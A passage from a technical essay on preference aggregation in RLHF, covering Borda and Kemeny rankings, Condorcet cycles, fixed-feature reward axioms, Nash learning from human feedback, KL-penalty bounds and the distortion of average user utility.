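For n responses, this construction contradicts (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 majorities, the most possible when there are no cycles. If we list the responses in majority order and cut the list at any point, the responses above the cut have a higher average Borda score than those below it, because every majority across the cut favours the response above it. So the fitted reward agrees with the majority on at least one pair across each cut.

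Suppose we draw a line between the two responses of every correctly ordered pair. If a line joins i and j, any response between them in the list has a lower Borda score than i or a higher one than j, so a line joins it to one of them. Each connected group of responses therefore occupies consecutive places in the list. Wherever the list is cut in two, some line crosses the cut, so there is only one group. Connecting n responses takes at least n − 1 lines, so at least n − 1 majorities are in the correct order.

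### The factor-five bound

The reversed majorities in the ten-response example are all close to even, so the reversals add little disagreement with people. On average, a random person disagrees with the best ranking on 22.01 pairs and with the fitted ranking on 22.09. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra (2006) proved that, in general, ordering by total win rate gives an average disagreement, or Kemeny score, at most five times the minimum.

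To compare positions in the proof, let b(i) be the sum of P(j over i) over all other responses j, which is the average number of responses that people prefer to i. For any ranking, let pos(i) be the number of responses above i.

1. In the best ranking, with Kemeny score K, the difference between pos(i) and b(i) is at most the total disagreement on pairs that include i. Each pair includes two responses, so these differences add up to at most 2K.
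2. The Borda ranking lists the responses in order of b(i), and no other ranking has a smaller total difference between pos(i) and b(i). Its total is therefore also at most 2K.
3. It follows that the positions of the responses in the two rankings differ by at most 4K in total. Diaconis and Graham proved that two rankings never disagree on more pairs than this total.
4. Reversing a pair changes the Kemeny score by at most one, so the Borda ranking scores at most K + 4K = 5K.

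The bound requires that every pair has a preference probability, that P(i over j) and P(j over i) add up to one, and that every pair counts equally. It does not require individual people to be consistent. Coppersmith and colleagues also constructed tournaments in which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to five.

The factor-of-five bound is informative only if some majorities exceed five sixths. If no majority exceeds 60 per cent, for example, every ranking disagrees with between 40 and 60 per cent of people on each pair, so even the worst ranking's K is at most 1.5 times that of the best. The bound also does not limit the contradicted margins, because K includes disagreement that no ranking can avoid. In the ten-response example, the best ranking contradicts no margins, while the fit contradicts a total of 0.072.

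### Rewards built on fixed features

Social choice theorists describe failures like these as violations of axioms. A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency if it returns the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority whenever such a ranking exists. Majority consistency requires the rule to put a response first if more than half of the people do. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank i above j if everyone prefers i to j.

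The fitted reward violates both majority axioms in Liu and colleagues' example with five labellers, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also uses. The fitted reward does satisfy Pareto optimality if rewards are unrestricted, labellers compare every pair equally often, and each labeller has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers i to j, then anyone who prefers j to a third response also prefers i to that response, so i has the higher Borda score.

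Even this guarantee fails when the reward must be a weighted sum of a response's fixed features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assuming that each person also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the features. They prove that a broad class of convex losses, including cross-entropy, then violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when every pair is compared equally often.

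In a two-feature version of their example, responses A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty per cent of people weight the features (1, 1) and rank the responses A, B, C. The others weight them (−1, 0) and rank the responses C, B, A. Every pairwise majority is 60 per cent, so by symmetry the fitted reward of B is halfway between those of A and C. The fitted weights must therefore be (t, 0) for some positive t.

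We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of A and B differ from the originals by (−ε, 0), and the copy of C differs by (−ε, 2ε). Both groups prefer the copy of C to C. But for small ε, the fitted weights stay close to (t, 0), so the copy gets a lower reward than C. The fitted reward therefore contradicts a unanimous preference, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle and the weights (1, 1) would not contradict any of them.

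Hollender and Kraiczy explain that comparisons on which people disagree penalise large weights, and so in effect limit how much weight the fit can give to features. Frequent comparisons, and those between responses with very different features, have the most influence on how the fit distributes that weight. C and its copy are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

A more flexible reward does not always remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters, even with only three people and two features. Their proofs choose the responses after fixing the size of the model. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, placed so that only one polynomial fits the disputed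 comparisons optimally, and that polynomial misorders a pair on which everyone agrees. The proofs do not show whether a model large enough to give each response its own reward would fail on the same data, but it would not fail if every pair were compared equally often.

### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that the usual way of collecting labels avoids the majority failures. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay one person to judge each comparison. They prove that if every pair of responses has exactly one label, the fitted reward satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

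With one label per pair, every preference probability in the data is 0 or 1, and the Borda score depends only on the number of wins. A Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has fewer. If the labels agree with a ranking, the win counts from top to bottom are n − 1, n − 2, and so on down to zero.

Xiao and colleagues introduce the assumption as "at most one" label per pair but prove the theorem for exactly one. Allowing missing labels changes the result little. If the labels contain no cycle, some reward agrees with all of them, and scaling it up brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero. Each contradicted label adds at least log 2 to the loss, so the fitted reward contradicts none. If one response beats all the others, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the fitted reward ranks it first.

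A more serious limitation is that each "majority" in this theorem is one person's choice. In the example with five labellers, two rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B, so C is the Condorcet winner. Suppose we independently choose a random labeller to judge each pair. Everyone prefers A to B, so only the two comparisons with C can vary, which gives four possible datasets.

| Label for A and C | Label for B and C | Probability | Fitted ranking |
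|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0.36 | C, A, B |
| C | B | 0.24 | three-way tie |
| A | C | 0.24 | A, C, B |
| A | B | 0.16 | A, B, C |

The theorem holds in every row, yet C comes first in only 36 per cent of the datasets and A in 40 per cent. A response's expected number of wins equals its total win rate in the population, so A averages 1.4 wins and C averages 1.2. Averaging over many such datasets therefore recovers the Borda ranking. A reward network probably does some of this averaging, since it learns from many similar prompts with different labellers.

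The outcome also depends on who labels which pairs. Xiao and colleagues quote a procedure in which one labeller ranks between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives a label for every pair. If one random labeller ranks all three responses in the example, C comes first 60 per cent of the time and the labels never form a cycle. Again, a network that averages over similar prompts would move back towards the Borda ranking.

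### Training on majority votes

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels that several people give each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. If rewards are unrestricted, the fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority, which is the Copeland rule. If everyone has a complete, consistent ranking, the method satisfies Pareto optimality, both majority axioms and Condorcet consistency.

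It also makes the number of contradicted majorities depend on the cycles. Treat each majority choice as a probability of 0 or 1. The Kemeny score then simply counts contradicted majorities, and the factor-five bound gives

F ≤ majorities contradicted ≤ 5F

When there are no ties, F is at most d, the number of cyclic triangles, so the fit contradicts at most 5d majorities. The ten-response example shows that standard training has no such bound.

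The method ignores the size of each majority, and close majorities take many labels to identify. Identifying the majority correctly 95 per cent of the time takes about 65 labels when the majority is 60 per cent and about 6,800 when it is 51 per cent.

With fixed features, training on majority votes still recovers the majority ranking if some weighted sum of the features can express it. The scaling argument for single labels applies here too. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair can contradict a unanimous preference. Their proposed method fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that some weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The method satisfies Pareto optimality and both majority axioms. It runs in polynomial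 time, but it requires information about which preferences are unanimous.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality when the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often.

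A short calculation shows why this works for the Bradley-Terry loss. Let u be a person's feature weights, scaled to length one, and let x be the feature difference in a comparison. The person's choice depends only on the sign of u·x. By symmetry, the average of sign(u·x) × x over all directions is a positive multiple of u. If θ denotes the fitted weights, the condition for minimum loss is

½ × average of sign(u·x) × x = average of [σ(θ·x) − ½] × x

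where the left-hand side averages over people as well as comparisons. The right-hand side is a positive multiple of θ, again by symmetry, so θ points in the direction of the average u. If everyone prefers one response to another, u·x is positive for every person, and therefore so is θ·x.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails. If 60 per cent of people share one direction and 40 per cent share another, the first group's ranking agrees with every majority, but the fitted direction lies between the two. Dong and colleagues describe Hollender and Kraiczy's result as a reweighted loss that enforces both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy claim only the first and show that the second can fail. Real responses are also unlikely to differ equally in every direction, so developers would have to select or reweight comparisons to approximate this.

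### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that counts the labels a reward predicts incorrectly. If labels are unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often and rewards are unrestricted, minimising this loss gives the Kemeny ranking. This ranking minimises the total margin of the majorities it contradicts, so it contradicts none when there are no cycles. Ge and colleagues found that the Kemeny rule can violate Pareto optimality when only some rankings are available, and the new loss has the same weakness when the features are fixed.

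Aouad and colleagues aim to rank responses by average utility. They show that the ordinary fit gives less weight to people who are sure of their choices. When feature differences are Gaussian, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights, with each person counted in proportion to the variance of their choices. This variance falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so the influence of people with extremely strong preferences levels off at a constant instead of vanishing in the limit, as Aouad and colleagues state it does.

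The sign estimator's guarantee requires that, for any two responses, the difference in utility varies symmetrically across individuals around its average. A majority then prefers i to j exactly when i has the higher average utility. Majority preferences therefore follow a ranking, so the guarantee covers only populations without Condorcet cycles. If utilities are linear and the data meet some further conditions, the angle between the estimated and true average weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels.

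Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated each persona's preference probabilities for 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted linear utilities to these probabilities and treated the fitted utilities as the true ones. With 200,000 training labels, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights from about 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs on which the reward disagreed with average utility fell from roughly 13 per cent to under 8 per cent. The simulation did not impose symmetry, so the improvement does not depend entirely on that assumption.

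The method also did better than an algorithm that sorts people into groups and fits a reward for each. With two groups, that algorithm improved on the ordinary fit, but with three or five it did worse.

Minimising the number of wrong labels is NP-hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues train on a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training. This approximation is not convex, so its minimum can be hard to find. They warn against the usual convex substitutes, such as the logistic loss, because these essentially reproduce the ordinary fit.

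## How badly the chosen response can lose to another

A policy trained hard on a reward model always gives the response the model ranks first. If that response is good, the model can put many others in the wrong order and do little harm. The remaining risk is that people would prefer another response to it, possibly by a large majority.

To measure this, let the win rate of a response j against a policy π be

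P(j over π) = Σ π(i) P(j over i), summing over all responses i

where P(j over j) counts as one half. The exploitability of π is the highest win rate of any response against it, minus one half. Rivals that mix several responses need no separate treatment, because their win rates are averages of the win rates of single responses. An exploitability of zero means that no rival wins more than half of the time.

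### From reward error to a lost comparison

Let y* be the response with the highest reward and y any other response. As before, write c(y,y*) for the part of the log-odds that the reward difference leaves unexplained. Since r(y) is at most r(y*),

log-odds of y over y* = r(y) − r(y*) + c(y,y*) ≤ c(y,y*)

and therefore P(y over y*) ≤ σ(c(y,y*)), where σ is the logistic function. This holds for any reward, however developers fitted it. The two sides are equal when y and y* have the same reward. In the three-ranking example, every reward is equal and the largest residual is log 2, so the bound is 2/3, which is exactly the share of people who prefer the best rival.

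The same argument works on the probability scale, where P(y over y*) − 1/2 is at most the residual that the least-squares scores leave. If labellers compare every pair equally often, this bound also applies to ordinary reward models, because the least-squares scores and the Bradley-Terry rewards both rank responses by Borda score and so have the same top response.

It gives an exact limit when each person has a consistent ranking. The residual for a pair is the sum of the cycle sums of all triangles that contain the pair, divided by n. On the probability scale no cycle sum exceeds 1/2, and n − 2 triangles contain the pair, so the residual is at most (n − 2)/(2n). Adding one half gives

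P(y over y*) ≤ 1 − 1/n

A population split equally among the n rotations of one ranking reaches this limit. In that population, (n − 1)/n of people prefer each response to the next one in the cycle, where the last response is followed by the first. Whichever response the policy chooses, the one before it in the cycle beats it with probability 2/3 for three responses, 9/10 for ten and 99/100 for a hundred.

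When a language model samples the responses to be compared, the fitted reward ranks them by their average win rate against a random sample. Let μ(i) be the probability of response i. The weighted version of the same calculation gives

P(y over y*) ≤ 1 − [μ(y) + μ(y*)]/2

If the chosen response and its rival together make up 40 per cent of the samples, at most 80 per cent of people can prefer the rival. The largest defeats involve responses that the model rarely generates.

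### A small average error can hide a large defeat

These bounds depend on the largest residual, and a small average residual does not rule out a large one. Suppose there are a hundred responses, called Y, Z and 98 others, and three groups of people:

- 51 per cent rank Z first, Y second and the others below them.
- 10 per cent rank Y first, then the others, and Z last.
- 39 per cent rank the others first, then Z, and Y last.

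Within each group, half of the people rank the 98 other responses in one order and half in the reverse order, so those responses all tie with one another. Z is the Condorcet winner because 90 per cent of people prefer it to Y and 51 per cent prefer it to each of the others. There is no Condorcet cycle. But 61 per cent prefer Y to each of the others, which gives Y a Borda score of 0.60 against 0.51 for Z. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y first, even though 90 per cent of people prefer Z to Y.

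The residual for Z over Y is 0.49, but the root-mean-square residual over all pairs is only 0.007, because nearly all of the error is in pairs that include Y or Z.

An ordinary evaluation would probably miss the problem. Developers often test a trained model by measuring how often people prefer its answers to an earlier model's. If the earlier model produces all hundred responses equally often, Y wins about 60 per cent of these comparisons. More generally, Borda scores average one half, so the response with the highest score always wins at least half of its comparisons with a random other response. Developers would find Z only if they searched for the response that beats Y most often.

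A different fitting method would also have helped here. The reward could minimise the largest residual instead of the cross-entropy. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the smallest largest residual any reward can achieve lies between one third of the largest triangle cycle sum and the whole of it. Taking longer loops into account gives the exact value, which is the largest average log-odds around any loop:

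smallest possible largest residual = max over loops of (cycle sum / number of responses in the loop)

No reward can do better, because its residuals around a loop add up to the cycle sum, and the largest of them is at least their average. To construct a reward that does this well, we subtract the largest loop average, m, from the log-odds ℓ(i,j) of every ordered pair, so that no loop has a positive total. We then define r(i) as the highest total of these reduced log-odds along any path that starts at i, counting the path that goes nowhere as zero. One path from i steps to j and then follows j's best path, so r(i) is at least ℓ(i,j) − m + r(j). The residual of i over j is therefore at most m, and swapping i and j shows that it is at least −m.

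The proof also works on the probability scale. In the example with a hundred responses, the largest average is 1/6, on loops from Z to Y to one of the other responses and back to Z. Every reward that achieves this bound ranks Z first. In the rotation population, the loop through all n responses has an average of 1/2 − 1/n, so no reward improves on equal rewards. The triangles alone would give a lower bound of only 1/6, for any n.

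### Cycle length and the best single response

With a hundred responses and no cycle, the problem was the fitted reward, because the policy could have given Z. Cycles determine whether a good single response exists.

Suppose that every response loses to some rival with a preference probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Start at any response, move to the rival that beats it, then to the rival that beats that one, and so on. The walk eventually returns to a response it has already visited, which completes a Condorcet cycle in which every majority is at least p. Let k be its length. A person with a consistent ranking agrees with at most k − 1 of the k preferences in the cycle, so the preference probabilities add up to at most k − 1. Hence kp ≤ k − 1, or

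k ≥ 1/(1 − p)

For every response to lose to another that 90 per cent of people prefer, there must be a cycle of at least ten responses. If no cycle is longer than three responses, some response never loses to one that more than two thirds of people prefer.

Having more cycles does not by itself make the chosen response lose more badly. Ten separate cycles of three, ranked one above another, force a reward to contradict ten majorities, but a policy can still give a response from the top cycle that loses to only one other response, which at most two thirds of people prefer. If people are instead split equally among the 30 rotations of one ranking of 30 responses, every response loses to another that 29 people in 30 prefer. Searching only for cycles of three would understate this danger, because when each person's preferences are consistent, at least one majority in any such cycle is no larger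 than two thirds.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A policy can vary its response. In the rotation population, a policy that gives each of the n responses equally often does not lose to any of them, because every response has a Borda score of one half.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a training method that looks for such policies directly. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a model of the preference probabilities replaces the scalar reward, and training aims for a policy that wins at least half of the time against every other policy. The problem is a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer:

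max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

The two win rates add up to one and both players have the same options, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player can guarantee a win rate of one half, but no more. A policy that guarantees this has zero exploitability, and if both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium. Social choice theorists call such a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses, a maximal lottery. One exists for any preference probabilities, with or without cycles.

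For three responses in a cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the amount by which the majority between the other two exceeds one half. If 51 per cent prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer B to C and 54 per cent prefer C to A, the probabilities are 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C. A reward model fitted to equally frequent comparisons would instead rank C first.

### When the equilibrium is a single response

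Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, the game has a single-response equilibrium if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that this equilibrium is unique. If a single response is an equilibrium, no rival beats it, so without ties it beats all of them. Conversely, a Condorcet winner is an equilibrium because no policy beats it. It also wins more than half of the time against any policy that sometimes gives another response, so no such policy can be an equilibrium.

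A cycle can therefore be harmless when there is also a Condorcet winner. In Liu and colleagues' four-response example, three responses form a cycle with preferences of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, and the fourth beats all three. The equilibrium always gives the fourth response, as does a policy trained hard on the fitted reward.

| Preferences | Condorcet cycle | Best rival of the reward model's top response | Best rival of the best single response |
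|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings, equal shares | yes | 67% | 67% |
| Ten rotations, equal shares | yes | 90% | 90% |
| Cycle of 51, 51 and 54 per cent | yes | 51% | 51% |
| The same cycle below a Condorcet winner | yes | 49% | 49% |
| Five labellers, two ABC and three CAB | no | 60% | 40% |
| Hundred responses, Y and Z | no | 90% | 49% |

Liu and colleagues also describe which responses the equilibrium uses when there is no Condorcet winner. Without ties, the responses divide in exactly one way into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a set whose members all lie on one Condorcet cycle, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. All equilibria use only responses from the top group, because any policy that uses a lower group can be beaten. If the policy also uses the top group, the same policy restricted to its top-group responses ties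 with the top-group part and beats the rest, so it wins more than half of the time. If the policy never uses the top group, any response in that group beats it. Cycles in lower groups therefore don't affect the equilibrium.

A response can be in the top group and still be left out of the mixture. In another of their examples, four responses form a cycle with majorities of two thirds. The only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of 1/3 each and excludes the fourth, which wins 4/9 of its comparisons against that mixture.

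There can also be several equilibria. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) prove that mixing all options equally is always an equilibrium of a harmonic game, which in the preference setting is a game where all Borda scores equal one half. They also show that when two players have the same number of options, this equilibrium is generically the only one, meaning that exceptions require special payoffs. Preference games with an even number of responses are such an exception. For example, with ten rotations, a policy that uses every second response around the circle, each with probability 1/5, also wins exactly half the time against every response.

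Mixing protects a policy only against an opponent who chooses a response before seeing the policy's answer. With ten rotations, for every answer the uniform policy gives, there is still another response that 90 per cent of people prefer. Koriyama and Liang use this in an example from *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. Three annotators hold the three rankings of the standard cycle, and one of them keeps asking for new answers until their favourite appears. On average, this takes three answers if each is drawn independently from the uniform equilibrium, and two if each new answer is the one that most people prefer to the previous one.

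### The effect of the KL penalty

In practice the KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto its top response. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(i) × exp(r(i)/β), so a constant reward leaves the policy equal to the reference model π_ref for any β. The rotation population produces a constant reward if labellers compare all pairs equally often and there are enough labels.

Training on a constant reward leaves the reference model unchanged, so how good the result is depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives all the responses equally often, it is already an equilibrium. But suppose that in the three-ranking example it gives A 80 per cent of the time, and B and C 10 per cent each. C then wins about 62 per cent of comparisons against it.

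Even when the reward should be constant, a finite number of labels makes some fitted rewards slightly higher than others by chance, and a small β magnifies the effect of these differences on the policy. The policy can then settle on a response that has no overall advantage, even though 90 per cent of people prefer another specific response to it.

NLHF usually includes a penalty as well. In the version that *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) uses, the first policy maximises, and the second minimises,

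P(π over π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has a unique equilibrium π_N, and its objective is at least one half against every opponent. A rival that always gives response y has a divergence of log(1/π_ref(y)) from the reference, so rearranging gives

P(y over π_N) − 1/2 ≤ β × log(1/π_ref(y))

The penalised equilibrium can lose to some responses, mainly ones that the reference model rarely produces. At β = 0.01, a response that the reference model produces one time in a hundred can beat the equilibrium at most about 54.6 per cent of the time.

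There is a matching bound for reward-based training. Koriyama and Liang study a policy π that maximises its average score minus the same penalty, where s(i) is the average win rate of response i against the reference model. This differs from the usual Bradley-Terry reward, but it makes the two methods easy to compare. The policy that always gives y was available during training, so s(y) exceeds π's average score by at most β × log(1/π_ref(y)). On the probability scale, the win rate of y against π is one half, plus this difference in scores, plus the average residual. Therefore

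P(y over π) − 1/2 ≤ β × log(1/π_ref(y)) + Σ π(i) c(y,i)

The first term is the same as for NLHF, and the second is the extra exposure from using a single score. When π always gives one response, the second term is a single residual. When π mixes responses, residuals of opposite sign can cancel, and they cancel completely if the scores are equal and π stays at the reference.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for a policy that stays at the reference, π_ref. In the penalised game, the best opponent's objective against π_ref exceeds one half by at least β × KL(π_ref ‖ π_N), which is positive unless π_ref is already the equilibrium, π_N. The bound weakens as β goes to zero. In the 80-10-10 example it then vanishes, although C still wins 62 per cent of the time.

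### How far apart the two policies can be

If all residuals are zero, Koriyama and Liang's score-based policy and the penalised NLHF equilibrium are identical. Koriyama and Liang also calculate how the two separate when the residuals are small compared with β:

π_N(y) ≈ π(y) × [1 + (1/β) × Σ π(i) c(y,i)]

The sum is the same average residual as in the bound on y's win rate. NLHF shifts probability towards responses that do better against the score-based policy than their scores predict. As the largest residual divided by β goes to zero, the approximation's error shrinks faster than that ratio. In a simulation with 20 responses, random rewards and random departures from them, the formula closely matched the actual difference between the two policies.

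Their stability theorem also gives an upper bound that holds even when the residuals are not tiny. It bounds the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. This distance is at most a constant times the largest residual divided by β, where the constant depends only on an upper limit for that ratio. Any rival's win rates against the two policies differ by at most this distance, so the theorem also limits how much more exploitable the score-based policy can be.

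The division by β makes the guarantee weak when the penalty is small. The three-ranking example has residuals of 1/6 on the probability scale, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives about 1.7. In the limit of no penalty, arbitrarily small residuals can make the two policies completely different. In Xing's example with ε = 0.04, reward-based training always gives B and the equilibrium always gives A, yet only 51 per cent of people prefer A to B. Two policies can therefore be far apart even when only a slim majority prefers one's responses to the other's.

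### Bounds from near-potential games

Game theorists studied a similar question before NLHF existed. In a potential game, a player's gain from switching choices equals the change in a single function of all the players' choices. If the probability of preferring response i to response j were always 1/2 + s(i) − s(j), where s is a response's score, the preference game would be a potential game with the function s(i) + s(j), and both players would choose the highest-scoring response.

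Candogan and colleagues' *Flows and Decompositions of Games* gives a general result that applies to games close to such a game. If no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, then at an equilibrium of one, no player of the other can gain more than 2ε by switching. Applied to preferences, with ε as the largest residual on the probability scale, this implies that no rival beats the top-scoring response with a probability above 1/2 + 2ε. The direct argument gives a tighter bound of 1/2 + ε, because a response always ties with itself, so one of the two payoffs in the comparison has no error. With ten rotations, ε is 0.4, so the direct bound is 90 per cent, while the general bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100 per cent.

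Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, consider players who repeatedly switch to better options. For language models, this corresponds to two policies taking turns adopting a response with a higher win rate against the other's current response. Suppose a player's gain from any switch differs by at most δ between the actual game and a nearby potential game. They prove that play then eventually stays among pairs of choices where no switch gains more than δ times the number of possible pairs.

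The proof uses the same cancellation as cycle sums. If play returns to an earlier pair of choices, the gains along the way add up to zero in the potential game. In the actual game, they add up to at most δ times the number of steps, so no single gain can exceed that total.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of responses n grows, because there are n² pairs of choices. When three responses form a cycle of 51 per cent majorities, and the nearby potential game gives them equal scores, δ is 0.02 and the theorem allows gains of up to 18 percentage points. No switch gains more than two points, although the switching never stops. With ten responses, the theorem is informative only if δ is below 0.01, since no switch can change a win rate by more than 100 percentage points.

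## The loss in average user utility

Exploitability measures how many people prefer another response, not how strongly they prefer it. A policy can therefore win at least half of its comparisons against every rival and still give people less than half of the benefit they could have had. The chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant is an example, because most of its users only slightly prefer the answer without it.

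### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as a ratio in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each user has their own utility, between 0 and 1, for every response. A policy's average utility is the mean over all users and over the responses it gives. The ratio is the highest average utility that any policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. The method's distortion is this ratio for the population that makes it largest, so a distortion of 1 means that the method loses no average utility in any population.

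The training method uses only comparisons, in which a user with utilities u(i) and u(j) picks response i over response j with probability σ(β[u(i) − u(j)]), where σ is the logistic function. Each user therefore follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the preference probabilities pooled across users may not. The parameter β sets how reliably users pick what they prefer, and is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is usually also written β. At β = 5, a user picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. The bounds below assume unlimited users, each of whom may judge only one pair.

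The randomness in users' choices makes the problem easier. A nearly indifferent Bradley-Terry user chooses almost at random, so users who care more have more influence on the preference probabilities. A user who always picks the preferred response gives the same label whether the difference in utility is enormous or negligible. Voting theorists traditionally assume that voters behave this way, and under that assumption the distortion of even the best randomised voting rule grows with the number of options, and the distortion of the Borda rule is infinite.

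### Straight lines around the logistic curve

If the probability of picking i over j rose linearly with u(i) − u(j), averaging over users would lose nothing, and a majority would always prefer the response with the higher average utility. But the logistic curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong has less than ten times the effect on that probability. Gölz and colleagues bound the resulting loss by enclosing the curve between straight lines.

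Let h = σ(β) − 1/2. For utility differences between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the chord that joins its two ends, which has slope h. For negative differences the two lines swap roles. It follows that

σ(β[u(i) − u(j)]) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) u(i) − h u(j)

When u(i) is at least u(j), the tangent gives (β/4)[u(i) − u(j)], and replacing the second β/4 by the smaller number h can only increase this. When u(i) is lower, the chord gives h[u(i) − u(j)], and replacing the first h by β/4 can only increase it. The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so it survives averaging. With U for average utility,

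P(i over j) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) U(i) − h U(j)

The same inequality holds for policies. Let π be any policy and π* the one with the highest average utility. The win rate of π against π* is at least one half minus the exploitability of π, so

U(π*) ≤ λ U(π) + exploitability/h

λ = β/(4h) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

The equilibrium of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has zero exploitability, so its distortion is at most λ. This bound is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and it approaches β/2 for large β. If users pick the worst possible response over the best in one comparison out of a hundred, β is about 4.6 and λ is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

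### A large loss with two responses

The Pell Grant example had only two responses, so no cycle was possible. Two responses are also enough to bring the loss as close to λ as we like. Let β = 5, and suppose 4.8 per cent of users have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other 95.2 per cent have a utility of 0 for A and 0.02 for B. The first group picks A 99.3 per cent of the time, but the second picks B only 52.5 per cent of the time. Overall, B wins 50.01 per cent of comparisons, so a policy trained hard on the fitted reward always gives B, and so does NLHF. But A's average utility is 0.048 and B's is 0.019, a ratio of 2.52.

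We can get closer to λ by replacing 0.02 with a smaller number ε and choosing the size of the first group so that the comparisons split almost evenly. The ratio of the two averages is then close to [σ(βε) − 1/2]/(εh), which rises to λ as ε shrinks. The ratio cannot exceed λ, because the linear inequality bounds it whenever at least half of the choices favour B.

A Bradley-Terry reward fits this example exactly and selects a response that no rival beats, so the other four gaps are all zero.

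Gölz and colleagues extend this population to many responses to show that no method can improve on λ. A small minority values only one special response, everyone else slightly prefers all the others to it, and the group sizes make every preference probability one half. If each user judges one pair, the data are fair coin flips whichever response is special, so with m responses no method can guarantee picking the special one with probability above 1/m. If each user judges several pairs, correlations between those judgements might reveal the minority. The bound still applies to any method, including RLHF and NLHF, that picks a response with probability at most 1/m when it loses to every other response by a majority.

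The absolute loss can be small even when the ratio is high. In the example, users lose 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the absolute loss goes to zero as the ratio approaches λ. A more balanced population loses more. If 41.6 per cent of users have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the rest have 0 for A and 0.35 for B, comparisons again split almost evenly. A slight shift towards B then lowers average utility by about 0.21, with a ratio of about 2.04.

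### A cycle that costs nothing

Now take three responses and three groups of equal size, and rotate the utilities 1, 1/2 and 0 among them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Third group | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two groups prefer A to B by 1/2, and the other prefers B to A by 1. The preference probability is therefore

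P(A over B) = [2σ(β/2) + σ(−β)]/3

and by symmetry B over C and C over A have the same value. It exceeds one half for every β above zero, because the flattening curve gives two differences of 1/2 more weight than a single difference of 1. At β = 5 it is 0.618, so the three responses form a Condorcet cycle.

Any reward that scores the responses differently contradicts at least one of these majorities. The best-fitting reward gives all three the same score, which misses the log-odds by 0.48 on every pair and leaves an excess cross-entropy of 0.028 nats. If a policy always gives one response, another is preferred to it with probability 0.618. Every policy still has an average utility of exactly 1/2, so no average utility is lost. The same holds for ten responses with evenly spaced utilities rotated over ten groups, even when β is so large that users choose each response over the next almost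 90 per cent of the time.

The two examples rule out any upper bound on distortion that falls to one when there are no cycles, and any lower bound that rises above one whenever there is a cycle. The cyclic part, the excess cross-entropy and the exploitability are all zero in the two-response example, so using any of them in place of the number of cycles does not help.

No other function of the pooled preference probabilities can determine the loss either. The 50.01 per cent majority for B would also arise if every user had a utility of 0.50000 for A and 0.50008 for B. B would then be the best response for every user, so always giving B would lose no utility.

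### The additional loss from a fitted reward

RLHF can do worse than λ because its top response can lose to other responses. Without a KL limit, the policy gives the response with the highest Borda score, defined here as its average win rate against responses drawn from the comparison distribution μ. Gölz and colleagues bound the loss by applying the linear inequality twice.

1. The top response y* wins at least half of its comparisons with random samples, so the samples' average utility is at most λ U(y*).
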